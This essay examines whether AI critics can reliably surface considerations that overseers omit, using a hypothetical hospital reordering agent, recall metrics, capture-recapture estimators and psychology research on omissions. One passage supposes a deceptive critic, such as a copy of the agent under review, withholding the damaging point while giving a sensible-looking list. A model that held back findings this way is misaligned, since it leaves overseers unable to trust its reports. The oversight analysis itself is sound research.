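# Can AI Critics Reliably Find the Considerations That Overseers Leave Out?

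## What an omission is, and why overseers turn to critics

An AI critic is a language model asked to point out what is wrong with a piece of work, or missing from it, before an overseer decides what to do about it. The overseer is a person or group, and the work may be a plan, an argument or the output of another AI system. Critics are part of scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues defined in 2016, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues described the problem more specifically as how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

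Early tests of critics dealt mostly with mistakes. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) defined the ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", and scored a critic on whether it correctly judged an answer to be right or wrong. But a decision can go badly even when everything the overseer reads is true, because a consideration is missing: a risk, an option, a counterexample or a fact that should affect the decision. A critic could be excellent at catching false statements and still be poor at supplying missing considerations.

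### A hospital plans to let an agent reorder its medicines

Suppose a hospital plans to have an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, reorder its medicines. The plan is realistic, as the consultancy Gartner (2026) advises hospitals to prepare for supply rooms that track stock and reorder supplies with minimal human involvement. Manual reordering also has obvious weaknesses. At Texas Children's, technicians at 13 pharmacy sites reordered whatever seemed to be missing from a bin (Becker's Hospital Review, *How Texas Children's cut pharmacy inventory costs*).

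The hospital's safety officer is the overseer. The officer first lists 12 risks, all of them ways the agent might malfunction. The officer then lists three options: use the agent everywhere, try it on one ward, or have a pharmacist approve its orders. Finally, the officer claims that "the agent never orders a dangerous quantity".

The list of risks leaves out hoarding. *Better and Faster Hoarding Wins*, in Pharmacy Times, points out that buying at the first hint of a shortage can drain the supply chain and create the shortage that buyers feared. *ASHP guidelines on managing drug product shortages* (Fox and McLaughlin, 2018) also names hoarding on rumours among the practices that can affect a hospital's stock. An agent that reads supplier notices all day and orders within seconds could hoard faster than any purchasing clerk. The officer was looking for malfunctions, and an agent can cause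 this harm while working as intended.

The options leave out any solution that doesn't use AI. The Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a pharmacy department that traced missed and late doses to its ordering workflow. The department gave each drug a series of cards with a fixed order quantity, a method known as kanban, and stock-outs fell by 32% over two years. An officer who compares only ways of using the agent won't consider whether the cards would work better.

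The officer has not thought of a counterexample to the claim. PAAS National, in *Why the Unit of Measure Matters in Audits*, describes a prescription for insulin pens with the quantity "15" and no unit, which could mean 15 millilitres, 15 pens or 15 boxes. A purchase order without a unit could likewise pass a numerical cap and still bring boxes when the ward wanted pens. An order that is too small is also a counterexample, because it leaves patients without their doses, but someone who reads "dangerous" as "too large" will not look for one.

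Each of these counterexamples is a witness, a concrete example that proves a gap exists. The officer can check the order for "15" without trusting whoever found it. Hoarding is harder to settle because the officer still has to judge how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

### Omission and commission

All three gaps are omissions, meaning considerations absent from the material or from the overseer's own list. A commission is a statement that is present but wrong, such as an incorrect maximum dose in the hospital's plan. Medicine has the same distinction for actions. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, defines an error as either doing something wrong or failing to do the right thing.

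False statements and omissions call for different kinds of checking. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that a reader of an AI-drafted legal document can look up a fabricated citation, but when the draft leaves out a controlling precedent, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". Williams concludes that the only way to find the missing precedent is to do the work again.

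That conclusion is too strong where a suitable document exists. When an AI system writes up a medical consultation, a checker can compare the note with the transcript and find, for example, that the patient mentioned an allergy the note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies this kind of checking. Such an omission is source-bound, meaning that comparison with a given document can establish it. An open-ended omission, typically an unforeseen risk, is one for which no document lists what should have been there.

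The same gap can move from one class to the other. Hoarding is in the pharmacists' guidelines, so an officer who has them open can find it by comparison. But the guidelines are only a partial record of what can go wrong with ordering, whereas a transcript is a full record of what doctor and patient said. The guidelines also date from 2018 and were not written about AI agents. Anything the comparison misses remains open-ended. Williams makes a related contrast between searching a fixed set of documents, where the number of relevant ones is finite, and judging a newly written text, which has no such set. One can calculate a critic's recall, the share of all valid considerations that it raises, only with a fixed set, because otherwise the total is unknown.

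### Hard cases

The officer's list also leaves out the colour of the agent's dashboard, but nobody would call that an omission. The philosopher Randolph Clarke gives a reason in his 2014 book *Omissions*, which Nelkin and Rickless discuss in their review. He argues that an absence counts as an omission only if some "norm, standard, or ideal" calls for the missing thing. His example is a man who promises his wife to buy milk on the way home and forgets. The man's failure to buy milk is an omission because he promised to buy it, but it would not be one for another driver who passed the same shop and had made no such promise. Clarke accepts that the concept has no sharp boundary.

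An overseer's decision determines which considerations are needed. American securities law defines how much a missing fact must matter, and its definition carries over fairly well. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed the vote. The Court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder "might" find important, partly because companies afraid of liability could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". If we apply the Court's test to a reasonable safety officer instead of a shareholder, hoarding counts as an omission even if the hospital would go ahead regardless. A critic that raises the dashboard's colour has found no omission and has lowered its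 precision, the share of its points that are valid.

A missing caveat is trickier. Suppose the agent's vendor writes that the agent placed no dangerous order during a six-month trial, but leaves out that a pharmacist approved every order first. The sentence is true but misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court called such statements half-truths and distinguished them from pure omissions, where a speaker is silent and nothing gives the silence special meaning. The law firm Patterson Belknap, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quotes the Court's illustration, in which a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The company in the case stored fuel oil and had not discussed a coming limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. The Court held that the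 fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

That may be a sensible limit on who can sue, but either kind of silence can spoil an overseer's decision. A more useful test here is how the fault would be repaired. A fault is a commission if repairing it means deleting or changing a statement, and an omission if it means only adding something. By this test the vendor's sentence contains an omission, though the sentence gives a critic somewhere to start, by asking "under what conditions?"

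Some faults are both omissions and commissions. The officer's claim about dangerous quantities is a commission because it is false and has to be removed, but the officer's list also omits the unlabelled "15" that refutes it. One example from Luo and colleagues has the same structure. A model calculating the price of a razor overlooks that the second pack is free and arrives at 75 cents instead of the correct 25. The forgotten fact produced a wrong number that a critic can start from, whereas the missing hoarding risk produced no visible error.

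Content can also be present but not good enough. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) scores omitted, incorrect and insufficient content separately. In Roy's example, a user's files suddenly have strange extensions and will not open. One answer never mentions disconnecting the computer from the network, which is an omission. It also recommends removing the virus and running System Restore, although the task required the user to preserve the files as evidence. Anyone counting only omissions would miss that dangerous advice. Under Roy's scoring, silence fails a requirement to do something but can satisfy a requirement not to do something. For example, a plan that buys nothing from unlicensed wholesalers need not mention them.

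Researchers do not all classify these cases the same way. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, compares its categories with those of an earlier audit. The earlier audit had a "partially correct" class, which includes some cases that the newer audit counts as omissions and some that it counts as wrong output. Two published omission rates may therefore differ only because the studies define omissions differently.

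### The argument for critics

Overseers turn to critics because they lack the time and knowledge to check everything themselves. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human supervision is hard to scale because an agent may work faster than anyone can check, or in a field the reviewer does not know. Another approach is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the purpose of debate as using competition to surface information that a weaker judge may otherwise miss.

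Much of the hope for debate rests on an asymmetry. In many fields, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, explain the hypothesis, finding the flaw in a false statement may be easier than verifying a true one directly. Yet this is a hypothesis about commissions. The flaw in a false statement is somewhere in the statement or in the reasoning behind it, and a critic can go through that line by line. A missing risk could be anywhere. So the case for relying on critics for completeness needs its own argument, and it takes five premises:

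1. Overseers miss considerations that matter, and do not notice that they have missed them.
2. A critic can produce those considerations.
3. The critic will produce them when the overseer asks for a critique.
4. The overseer can recognise the valid points and use them.
5. What is still missing after that is small, or the overseer can estimate how large it is.

Premise 1 depends largely on the words "do not notice." An officer who knew the plan was weak on supply-chain effects could call a purchasing specialist, so the critic is meant for gaps the officer does not suspect.

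Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A model might explain hoarding in detail when asked whether the agent could make a shortage worse, but return six points about alarm thresholds when asked only what the list of 12 risks lacks. Asking the direct question shows what the critic can produce, but an officer who could ask it would already have thought of the risk.

Premise 4 is needed because critics sometimes invent problems, a weakness that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in model-written critiques. The officer has to sort real points from invented ones, and someone who did not think of hoarding may also struggle to judge whether it is a serious worry.

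Losses at these steps multiply. Take some invented numbers: the officer's list lacks ten considerations, the critic is able to produce eight of them, it actually raises six of those eight, and the officer accepts four of the six. The share repaired is

8/10 × 6/8 × 4/6 = 4/10.

Although no single step looks disastrous, six of the ten considerations are missing by the end. The officer sees only the four that were included and can't tell from them how many others were left out.

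This is why premise 5 differs from the others. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to justify using a critic, provided that the added points are worth the time spent reading its output. But to decide when to stop looking and sign the plan, the officer also needs some idea of how much is still missing.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

Whether critics find omissions reliably depends on what "reliably" means. In the weakest sense, it means high average recall, where a critic raises, say, 80% of the valid considerations across many plans. That average can hide complete failure on a single plan. If five plans have the same number of valid considerations, a critic that finds all of them for four plans and none for the fifth also scores 80%.

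A safety officer will care more about recall on severe considerations than about overall recall. Roy calls a required point critical if omitting it from an otherwise adequate answer would create a credible safety risk, defeat the task, make a key decision infeasible or seriously distort the conclusion. Even a one-line omission can be critical. PSNet describes a heart-failure patient who was sent home on a diuretic with an appointment in four weeks and no instruction to have a laboratory test sooner. Ten days later, the patient was in the emergency department with kidney injury and critically low potassium. Suppose the hospital's plan omits ten considerations, and only hoarding and the unlabelled "15" could badly hurt a patient. Most officers would rather have a critic that raises just those two, with 20% recall, than one that raises only the other eight, with 80% recall.

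The most demanding sense is recall that holds when the author or the critic has reason to hide something. Recchia and colleagues note that most scalable-oversight methods ultimately aim to help a judge find errors in the work of AI systems that may be misaligned or deceptive. Human authors can have motives too, as when a vendor writes the safety plan for its own product. An author who conceals a risk, unlike one who overlooks it, can choose the place where a reviewer is least likely to look, so recall measured on accidental omissions may say little about deliberate ones. If the critic holds back, perhaps because the vendor supplies it or because it is a copy of the agent under review, the officer may receive a long and sensible list of points that omits the damaging one.

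## Measuring recall when nobody has the full list

Suppose for now that the hospital's plan carries exactly 30 valid risks, and that somebody holds the full list. The safety officer has 12 of them. A critic reads the plan and raises 20 valid risks, 11 of which the officer had already listed. That gives the critic's recall:

recall = valid considerations raised / all valid considerations = 20/30 = 67%

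The officer gains little from hearing 11 of those risks again. Marginal recall counts only what the officer had missed:

marginal recall = missed considerations raised / all considerations the officer missed = 9/18 = 50%

The critic raised 11 of the 12 risks the officer had listed but only 9 of the 18 the officer had missed, so it closed half of the officer's gap and left nine risks on neither list. Its overall recall is higher, at 20 of 30, because it was more likely to raise a risk the officer had already listed. A similar pattern is likely whenever the risks that come easily to people also come easily to a model trained on what people write. In those cases, a study that reports only recall will overstate what the overseer gains.

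If the critic made 25 points in all, then

precision = valid points raised / all points raised = 20/25 = 80%

This figure also overstates the critic's performance. The officer's list contains only valid risks, so all five invalid points are new to the officer. Of the 14 new points, 9 (64%) are valid.

Severity-weighted recall gives each consideration a weight according to how much harm it could do:

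severity-weighted recall = total weight of valid considerations raised / total weight of all valid considerations

If hoarding and orders in the wrong unit weigh 10 each and the other 28 risks weigh 1 each, the total weight is 48. A critic that raises 20 risks including those two scores 38/48, or 79%, while one that raises 20 of the minor risks scores 20/48, or 42%. Plain recall is 67% for both, because each raises 20 of the 30 risks.

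Agreeing on the weights is difficult. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse videotapes of the same four usability tests and note the problems people had while trying out a product. The evaluators found 93 problems in total, and each then picked the ten most severe from the full set. No problem appeared on all four lists. A severity-weighted score can therefore depend heavily on whose weights the experimenter uses.

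### Four ways to get a denominator

In practice somebody has to construct the total, and each way of doing so goes wrong differently.

An experimenter can plant a known number of omissions by deleting considerations from a complete plan, then count how many the critic restores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea back to at least 1972, when Mills proposed adding artificial defects to software before testing it. If testers find eight of ten planted defects, they infer that they have also found about 80% of the real ones. That inference fails if planted defects are easier to find, and Musa and colleagues argued that they are much easier. Tests of AI critics on inserted bugs face the same objection.

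Deletion can also leave traces, such as a budget line for pharmacist overrides in a plan that no longer mentions overrides. Experimenters can only delete risks that someone foresaw, and a critic that notices a real gap they did not plant may be marked down for it. Briand and colleagues used documents that partly address these problems, because the defects were real mistakes that the experimenters had put back. Some dated from when the documents were written, and others had surfaced in later stages of development.

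A second method is to have experts write down in advance what a good answer must contain. Roy did this to test whether models leave out more critical information in Bengali than in English. Before running any model, Roy fixed a list of 743 required information units, 348 of them critical, across 157 tasks. Three models then answered every task in English, in Bengali and in a mixture of the two, which gave 1,413 responses.

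No model omitted more than 3% of critical units in any language, and the omission rates in Bengali and English differed by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +1.5). But the share of tasks that models completed in full was 9.3 points lower in Bengali. The two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, accounted for the entire drop, while GPT-6.1 Sol showed no gap. Qwen fell short on 35 critical units in English and 67 in Bengali, but only five of the 32 extra failures were omissions. In most of the others, Qwen mentioned the point but got it wrong or treated it too thinly. An AI judge scored the responses, and in a blind check of 81 units, a native speaker agreed with it on 79 about whether the content was missing.

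These models were answering questions, not criticising plans, but the same scoring problem applies to critics. A critic that writes "consider supply problems" has arguably mentioned hoarding. If a bare mention earns full credit, the critic's recall will overstate how useful it is to the officer.

The near-zero omission rate also reflects the kind of list Roy used. The required units came from the task prompts, so a careful reader could work out most of them. An AI coding assistant helped draft the lists, and human reviewers then checked them. Lists made this way may lack the points that models tend to overlook, in which case a model would lose no marks for omitting them.

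The third method is to pool what many reviewers found and treat the merged list as the total. As Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, a lone evaluator then always scores 100%, and two evaluators average at least 50% even if they find none of the same problems. Scores fall as groups get larger. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals analysed the same moderated test sessions, and each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine reported together. A tenth professional would probably have lengthened the list and lowered everyone's score.

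A pool can contain invalid points as well as miss valid ones. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute part of the disagreement between evaluators to criteria so vague that anything can pass as a usability problem. Unless someone removes the invalid points, a critic that omits them will score lower on recall.

Finally, one can wait to see which problems come to light. An incident log is strong evidence that the risks in it were real, but it omits risks that didn't occur or that nobody noticed. If each of the hospital's 30 risks has a 10% chance of occurring in a year, the first year's log will contain about three. With three incidents, a critic's measured recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The log can also underrate good critics. If the officer prevents hoarding by changing the plan after a critic's warning, hoarding never enters the log and the critic gets no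 credit.

### Agreement with human reviewers, and the advantage of length

Studies of AI peer review often use human reviews as the reference list. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 student projects in statistical modelling. The instructor produced each human review by combining reviews from about five students with his or her own comments. The main measure was "Human Overlap", the share of issues in the human review that the AI also raised. Four versions of an AI reviewer averaged between 32% and 36%.

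Such a number measures overlap with a human's points, which can differ widely from recall. In the hospital example, the critic raised 11 of the officer's 12 risks, so its overlap with the officer is 92%, but its recall is 67% and its marginal recall 50%. Overlap would be 100% for a critic that only copied the officer's list, and zero for one that found all 18 missing risks and nothing else. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a point outside the overlap may be an AI insight, an AI error or a human error.

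Overlap also depends on how thorough the human reviewers are. The average number of issues in the human reviews rose from 5.3 per project in 2021 to 9.9 in 2024, while overlap tended to fall. Lee and colleagues suggest more thorough human reviewing as one of several possible reasons, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the AI reviewers got worse.

Long critiques have an advantage on any measure of recall, because an extra point can raise coverage but never lower it. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, measured what share of the pooled human criticisms of a paper each review contained. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, GPT-5 covered 52%, while a human reviewer covered 27% of the other humans' criticisms. But GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. Across both venues studied,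 GPT-5 raised a median of 36 separate concerns per review and humans raised 11.

Fichtl and colleagues then adjusted for the number of weaknesses each review raised. For each paper, they took the average number that one human reviewer raised, drew every possible subset of that size from the longer review, and averaged the coverage. After this adjustment, GPT-5's lead largely disappeared. Lee and colleagues dealt with the same problem by telling their AI reviewers to make no more than 15 points.

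Neither correction gives a single correct figure. The raw number is relevant if the officer has time to read all 36 points and so receives the full coverage. The equal-length number is better for an officer who will stop after a page. In both cases precision has to appear next to recall. A critic that makes 100 points about the hospital's plan, 26 of them valid, has 87% recall but leaves the officer with 74 points to reject.

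### Estimating what nobody found

All of these methods count considerations that somebody already knows. Capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, also works on lists of risks.

Let the first critic find n1 of the N valid risks, and think of these as marked. A second critic then finds n2 risks, of which m are marked. If the second critic is as likely to find a marked risk as an unmarked one, the share of marked risks in its list should match the share in the whole population:

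m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1·n2 / m

If the first critic finds 20 risks, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second critic found half of the risks on the first one's list. This suggests that it finds about half of all the risks. Since it found 15, the total should be about 30. The combined list has 25, so about five risks are still missing.

Now suppose the two critics are similar, perhaps because they run on the same model, and both find 14 of the same risks instead of 10. The true total is still 30.

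| | Independent critics | Similar critics |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first critic | 20 | 20 |
| Found by the second critic | 15 | 15 |
| Shared | 10 | 14 |
| Combined list | 25 | 21 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 21.4 |
| Apparently still missing | 5 | 0.4 |
| Actually still missing | 5 | 9 |

The similar critics have found fewer risks between them, and yet their list looks complete. A little algebra shows why. Let p and q be the chances that the first and second critic raise a given risk, and let both vary from risk to risk. On average the critics share N × (mean p × mean q + covariance of p and q) risks, so that

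estimated N ≈ true N × (mean p × mean q) / (mean p × mean q + covariance)

If the same risks are easy for both critics to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the second column, the means multiply to 1/3 and the covariance is 2/15, so the estimate is 21.4 instead of 30. The estimate for the officer and the critic from the start of this section has the same problem. The officer found 12 risks, the critic found 20, and 11 were on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 21.8, barely more than the 21 already on their combined list.

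Critics that specialise in different kinds of risk produce the opposite error. If the two had shared only six risks, the estimate would have been 50. The most serious problem is risks that no critic would ever raise. They add nothing to n1, n2 or m, so the lists contain no evidence about them.

AI critics seem to miss the same things. Lee and colleagues' four AI reviewers all ran on one model, and each missed about two-thirds of the issues that humans raised. If their misses had been independent, about a fifth of the issues would have been missed by all four, but nearly half were.

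### How well such estimates have worked

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the use of capture–recapture to estimate the faults left after a software inspection to 1992. Briand and colleagues describe the first application, by Eick and colleagues, in which inspectors searched a software design separately before meeting. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and they thought so. Their agreement may support the estimates, but only weakly. Briand and colleagues also cite a later study in which inspectors estimated how much they had found. The median error was zero, but individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low.

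Briand and colleagues had a better test because they knew how many defects their documents contained. Professionals at a NASA centre had each read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, including some omissions. The researchers used these records to form every possible team of two to six inspectors, and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the actual number.

The estimates were usually too low. For teams of two, the estimator that corresponds to the formula above had a median error of −45%, so a document with 30 defects would typically seem to have about 17. The others the researchers considered correcting had median errors of −36% and −52%. With three inspectors, the same estimators were still 28% to 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

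Briand and colleagues tried to correct the bias by scaling every estimate up, but found that this didn't work for small teams. Scaling also magnifies the random error, and the right correction for one document was wrong for another.

The method may do better on coarser questions. In *Estimating the number of components with defects*, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues report that capture–recapture and related methods worked "quite well" in a case study. But they were estimating how many components of a system had defects after release, whereas a hospital officer needs to know about individual risks.

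Usability researchers arrived at a similar method from a different direction. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, modelled the number of problems that i evaluators or test users find as

Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

where λ is the chance that one of them finds an average problem. With two evaluators whose lists are equally long, solving for N gives exactly the capture–recapture formula. The curve fitted data from 11 studies closely. Estimates from two or three people were highly variable, but with six people the standard deviation fell to 9% of the observed total.

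The observed total was itself a pooled list, so a close fit shows that the curve can predict the size of the pool, but not necessarily the true number of problems. Nielsen and Landauer found that the model slightly underestimated even this pooled total for most interfaces. λ also varies too much to borrow from another study. At the average value of 0.31, five evaluators would find 84% of the problems, but at 0.12, the lowest value in the data, they would find 47%.

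Disagreement between evaluators gives a rough idea of how much single reviews miss. The usual measure is any-two agreement, the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number of distinct problems on their combined lists. *The evaluator effect* reports averages from 5% to 65% in eleven studies. Sauro collected 33 results and found a median of 27% overall and 59% in the studies where evaluators watched the same test participants. If two evaluators have equally long lists and an any-two agreement of 27%, the capture–recapture formula implies that a third of the problems are on neither list. The formula usually underestimates the total number of problems, so the real share is probably higher.

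### Using the points that only one critic raised

With more critics, one can learn from how often each risk turns up. An estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of distinct risks on the combined list (S), the number that exactly one critic raised (f1) and the number that exactly two raised (f2):

N = S + f1² / (2·f2)

Suppose four critics raise 24 distinct risks, of which six come from only one critic and three from exactly two. Chao's formula estimates the total as 24 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 30. If many risks were raised by only one critic, all four probably missed many others. The formula allows for some risks being harder to find than others, and statisticians generally treat the result as a lower bound.

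In the inspection data, Chao's estimators for defects of unequal difficulty had median errors closest to zero, but they occasionally gave totals that were far too high, especially for small teams. The formula is also undefined when f2 is zero. For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which also allows for unequal difficulty but gives steadier estimates.

Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next find will be new. It divides the number of items found only once (f1) by the total number of finds, repeats included. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's datasets, 15 people tested an office software package and found 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. Each person met about 16% of the problems, or 23, which makes roughly 350 finds in all. Dividing 76 by 350 gives 22%, so about one in five of the problems a sixteenth person met would have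 been new.

AI critics can bias both estimators in two ways. Four copies of one model will raise mostly the same points, so the list will seem complete. Invented problems make the list seem less complete, because a point that one critic made up is unlikely to appear in another critic's list. Someone has to remove the invalid points before counting.

### Deciding when two points are the same

These calculations all assume that we can tell whether two critics have raised the same risk, and small differences in that judgment can change the estimate. In the example where the critics raised 20 and 15 risks and shared 10, a generous judge who counts 12 matches gets an estimated total of 25, while a strict judge who counts 8 gets 37.5.

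In one of the student projects that Lee and colleagues studied, the code used the number of people currently infected where it should probably have used the number newly infected. All four AI reviewers caught this. In the human review, the closest comment was that the noise modelling might be "a misfit", which was a symptom of the same mistake. The AI system that matched the reviews' points treated these as two separate issues, so the AI reviewers got no credit for overlap. Lee and colleagues call that decision "not unreasonable". They also checked a sample of the matches the system made, which could not reveal the matches it missed. They judged 75% of the sample clearly right, 7.4% wrong and the rest open to dispute.

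Averages can hide such disagreements. When Fichtl and colleagues repeated their analysis with a matching method based on sentence similarity, average coverage only changed from 37% to 36%. But the two methods often disagreed about which points matched, and their scores for individual papers had a correlation of only 0.50. An average over many papers may therefore be fairly reliable even when the scores for individual papers are not. The average can still depend on the method, though, since one that compared only words put coverage at 13%.

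People also have trouble deciding which items match. Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 50 novice evaluators to match the usability problems they had found, first individually and then in teams, and had ten experts analyse the same problems. The individuals, the teams and the experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest giving up the assumption that a correct matching exists. For a study of critics, this means writing down the matching rule beforehand and reporting how the result changes under a stricter or looser one. Sauro found only one usability study that had defined its matching rule.

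### Running the same critic again

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so recall from a single run is partly luck. In Roy's study, each model answered each task once in each language, so the variation between runs is unknown.

Two critics with the same average recall can produce very different results over repeated runs. If critic A raises the same 20 of the hospital's 30 risks every time, while critic B raises a new random 20, both have 67% recall on any one run. After three runs, A's combined list still has 20 risks, but B's has about 29, because the chance that B misses a given risk three times is (1/3)³, or 4%. However, only about nine risks appear in all three of B's runs. An officer who can run the critic several times should prefer B. For an officer who will run it once and needs to know in advance which kinds of risk it will catch, A is more dependable.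 A study should therefore report both the share of considerations that appear in at least one run and the share that appear in every run.

However, repeated runs of one critic do not provide the independent lists that capture–recapture needs. Two runs of critic A share all 20 risks, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, although ten more risks exist. The formula estimates only how many risks this critic can produce under this request. This helps distinguish a critic that can raise the point about hoarding but often omits it from one that never raises it. But an officer who reruns the critic until nothing new appears still has no estimate of how many risks the critic cannot produce.

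## What people leave out, and what premortems and devil's advocates add

In the invented hospital example, the safety officer listed 12 risks and missed 18. Premise 1 is that real overseers have gaps like this and do not notice them. Psychologists have tested both parts of that claim since the 1970s. They have also tested the premortem and the devil's advocate, two remedies that need no AI. An AI critic is worth using only if it adds to what these remedies provide.

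### How much people leave out

Some of the clearest evidence concerns people's own goals. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, such as an MBA student's choice of internship. The participants then saw a longer list and marked every objective that was relevant to them. In all three studies, they had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The paper reports the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm.

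A safety officer who misses hoarding may know little about supply chains. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these participants' omissions, because people know their own goals better than anyone else does. The participants had failed to recall objectives that they then recognised on a list. The figure of one half is rough. Participants may have marked some goals only because they sounded sensible, which would exaggerate the gap between recognition and recall. The researchers' list may also have lacked some goals, which would hide part of the gap.

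People leave out options as well. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) gave people loosely defined problems, such as a shortage of parking at a university, and asked what could be done. Individuals missed many of the good actions that appeared in everyone's pooled answers. The true gap may be larger, because the pooled answers can also miss good actions.

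A later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), identifies two reasons for such gaps. People don't think broadly enough about the range of relevant objectives, and within that range they don't think deeply enough to name each one. The officer's list of risks lacks breadth because the officer considered only malfunctions and so missed hoarding. It also lacks depth, since it omits the order for "15" with no unit even though the officer had thought about dangerous quantities.

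Bond and colleagues then tried several ways of getting people to list more objectives. They showed some participants sample objectives, had others organise their objectives by category, and challenged still others to do better, with or without a warning that important objectives were missing. Category names and the challenge with a warning both increased the number of objectives without reducing their quality. The other methods helped less.

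These results suggest comparing an AI critic with an officer who has been given simple prompts, which is a tougher test than the more obvious comparison with the officer's first attempt. Suppose a critic raises nine risks that the officer had missed, as in the earlier example. If a few category headings and the sentence "you have left out some important risks" would have led the officer to five of them, the critic's advantage is four. Comparing the critic with the officer's first attempt would put it at nine.

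### Whether people notice the gap

The best-known test of whether people notice what is missing uses a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, drew one for a car that won't start, with six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree and estimated how often each branch would be responsible. Other groups saw a version with three of the six main branches removed, which are planted omissions in the terms used here.

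If people had noticed the gap, they would have moved the probability of the missing branches into "all other problems". Judging by the estimates from the full tree, that category should have received 47% in one version, but people gave it 14%, up from 8% when nothing was missing. In another version it should have received 61%, and people gave it 23%. Experienced car mechanics did better, but they raised the figure only about half as much as they should have.

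These people could see a line for other problems, and most drivers know that a battery can go flat. But without a branch to remind them, they treated a tree that lacked half its main causes as nearly complete.

The result also holds for professionals judging their own industry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) showed hospitality managers a fault-tree branch with six of its twelve causes removed. The managers assigned very little of the removed causes' probability to "all other". Dubé-Rioux and Russo attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

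In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) designed an experiment to separate availability from two other possible explanations. One is credibility, where people trust the tree because someone competent seems to have drawn it. The other is ambiguity, where people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Ambiguity is the least worrying, because someone who files a flat battery under "starting system" has thought of the battery, and the experiment then makes them look more forgetful than they are. Credibility and availability would both mislead a safety officer who reads a vendor's risk assessment.

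*Fault trees* also reports that people judged the same set of causes to be more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. A vendor's document that gives software faults eight lines and supply problems none will make software look like the main danger, even if every line is true.

Together, these experiments support both parts of premise 1, but the evidence for the second part is more indirect because participants were estimating probabilities in someone else's diagram and nobody had told them to look for gaps. An officer who deliberately searches the plan for missing risks should do better, although the participants in Bond and colleagues' studies were also searching deliberately and stopped at about half.

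### What one person knows and the group never hears

A hospital can also miss a risk that one of its own employees knows about. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together the four members still had all the facts, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

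Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a group decision in which the best choice is visible only to someone who combines what the members know separately. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of such decisions. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members each had all of it.

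Part of the reason is simple arithmetic, which Stasser and Titus later turned into a model. Suppose each person has a chance p of mentioning any given fact that he or she knows. A fact that n people know then comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

This has the same form as Nielsen and Landauer's curve for usability problems. If p is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. So discussion tends to repeat what everyone knew beforehand, even if nobody withholds anything on purpose.

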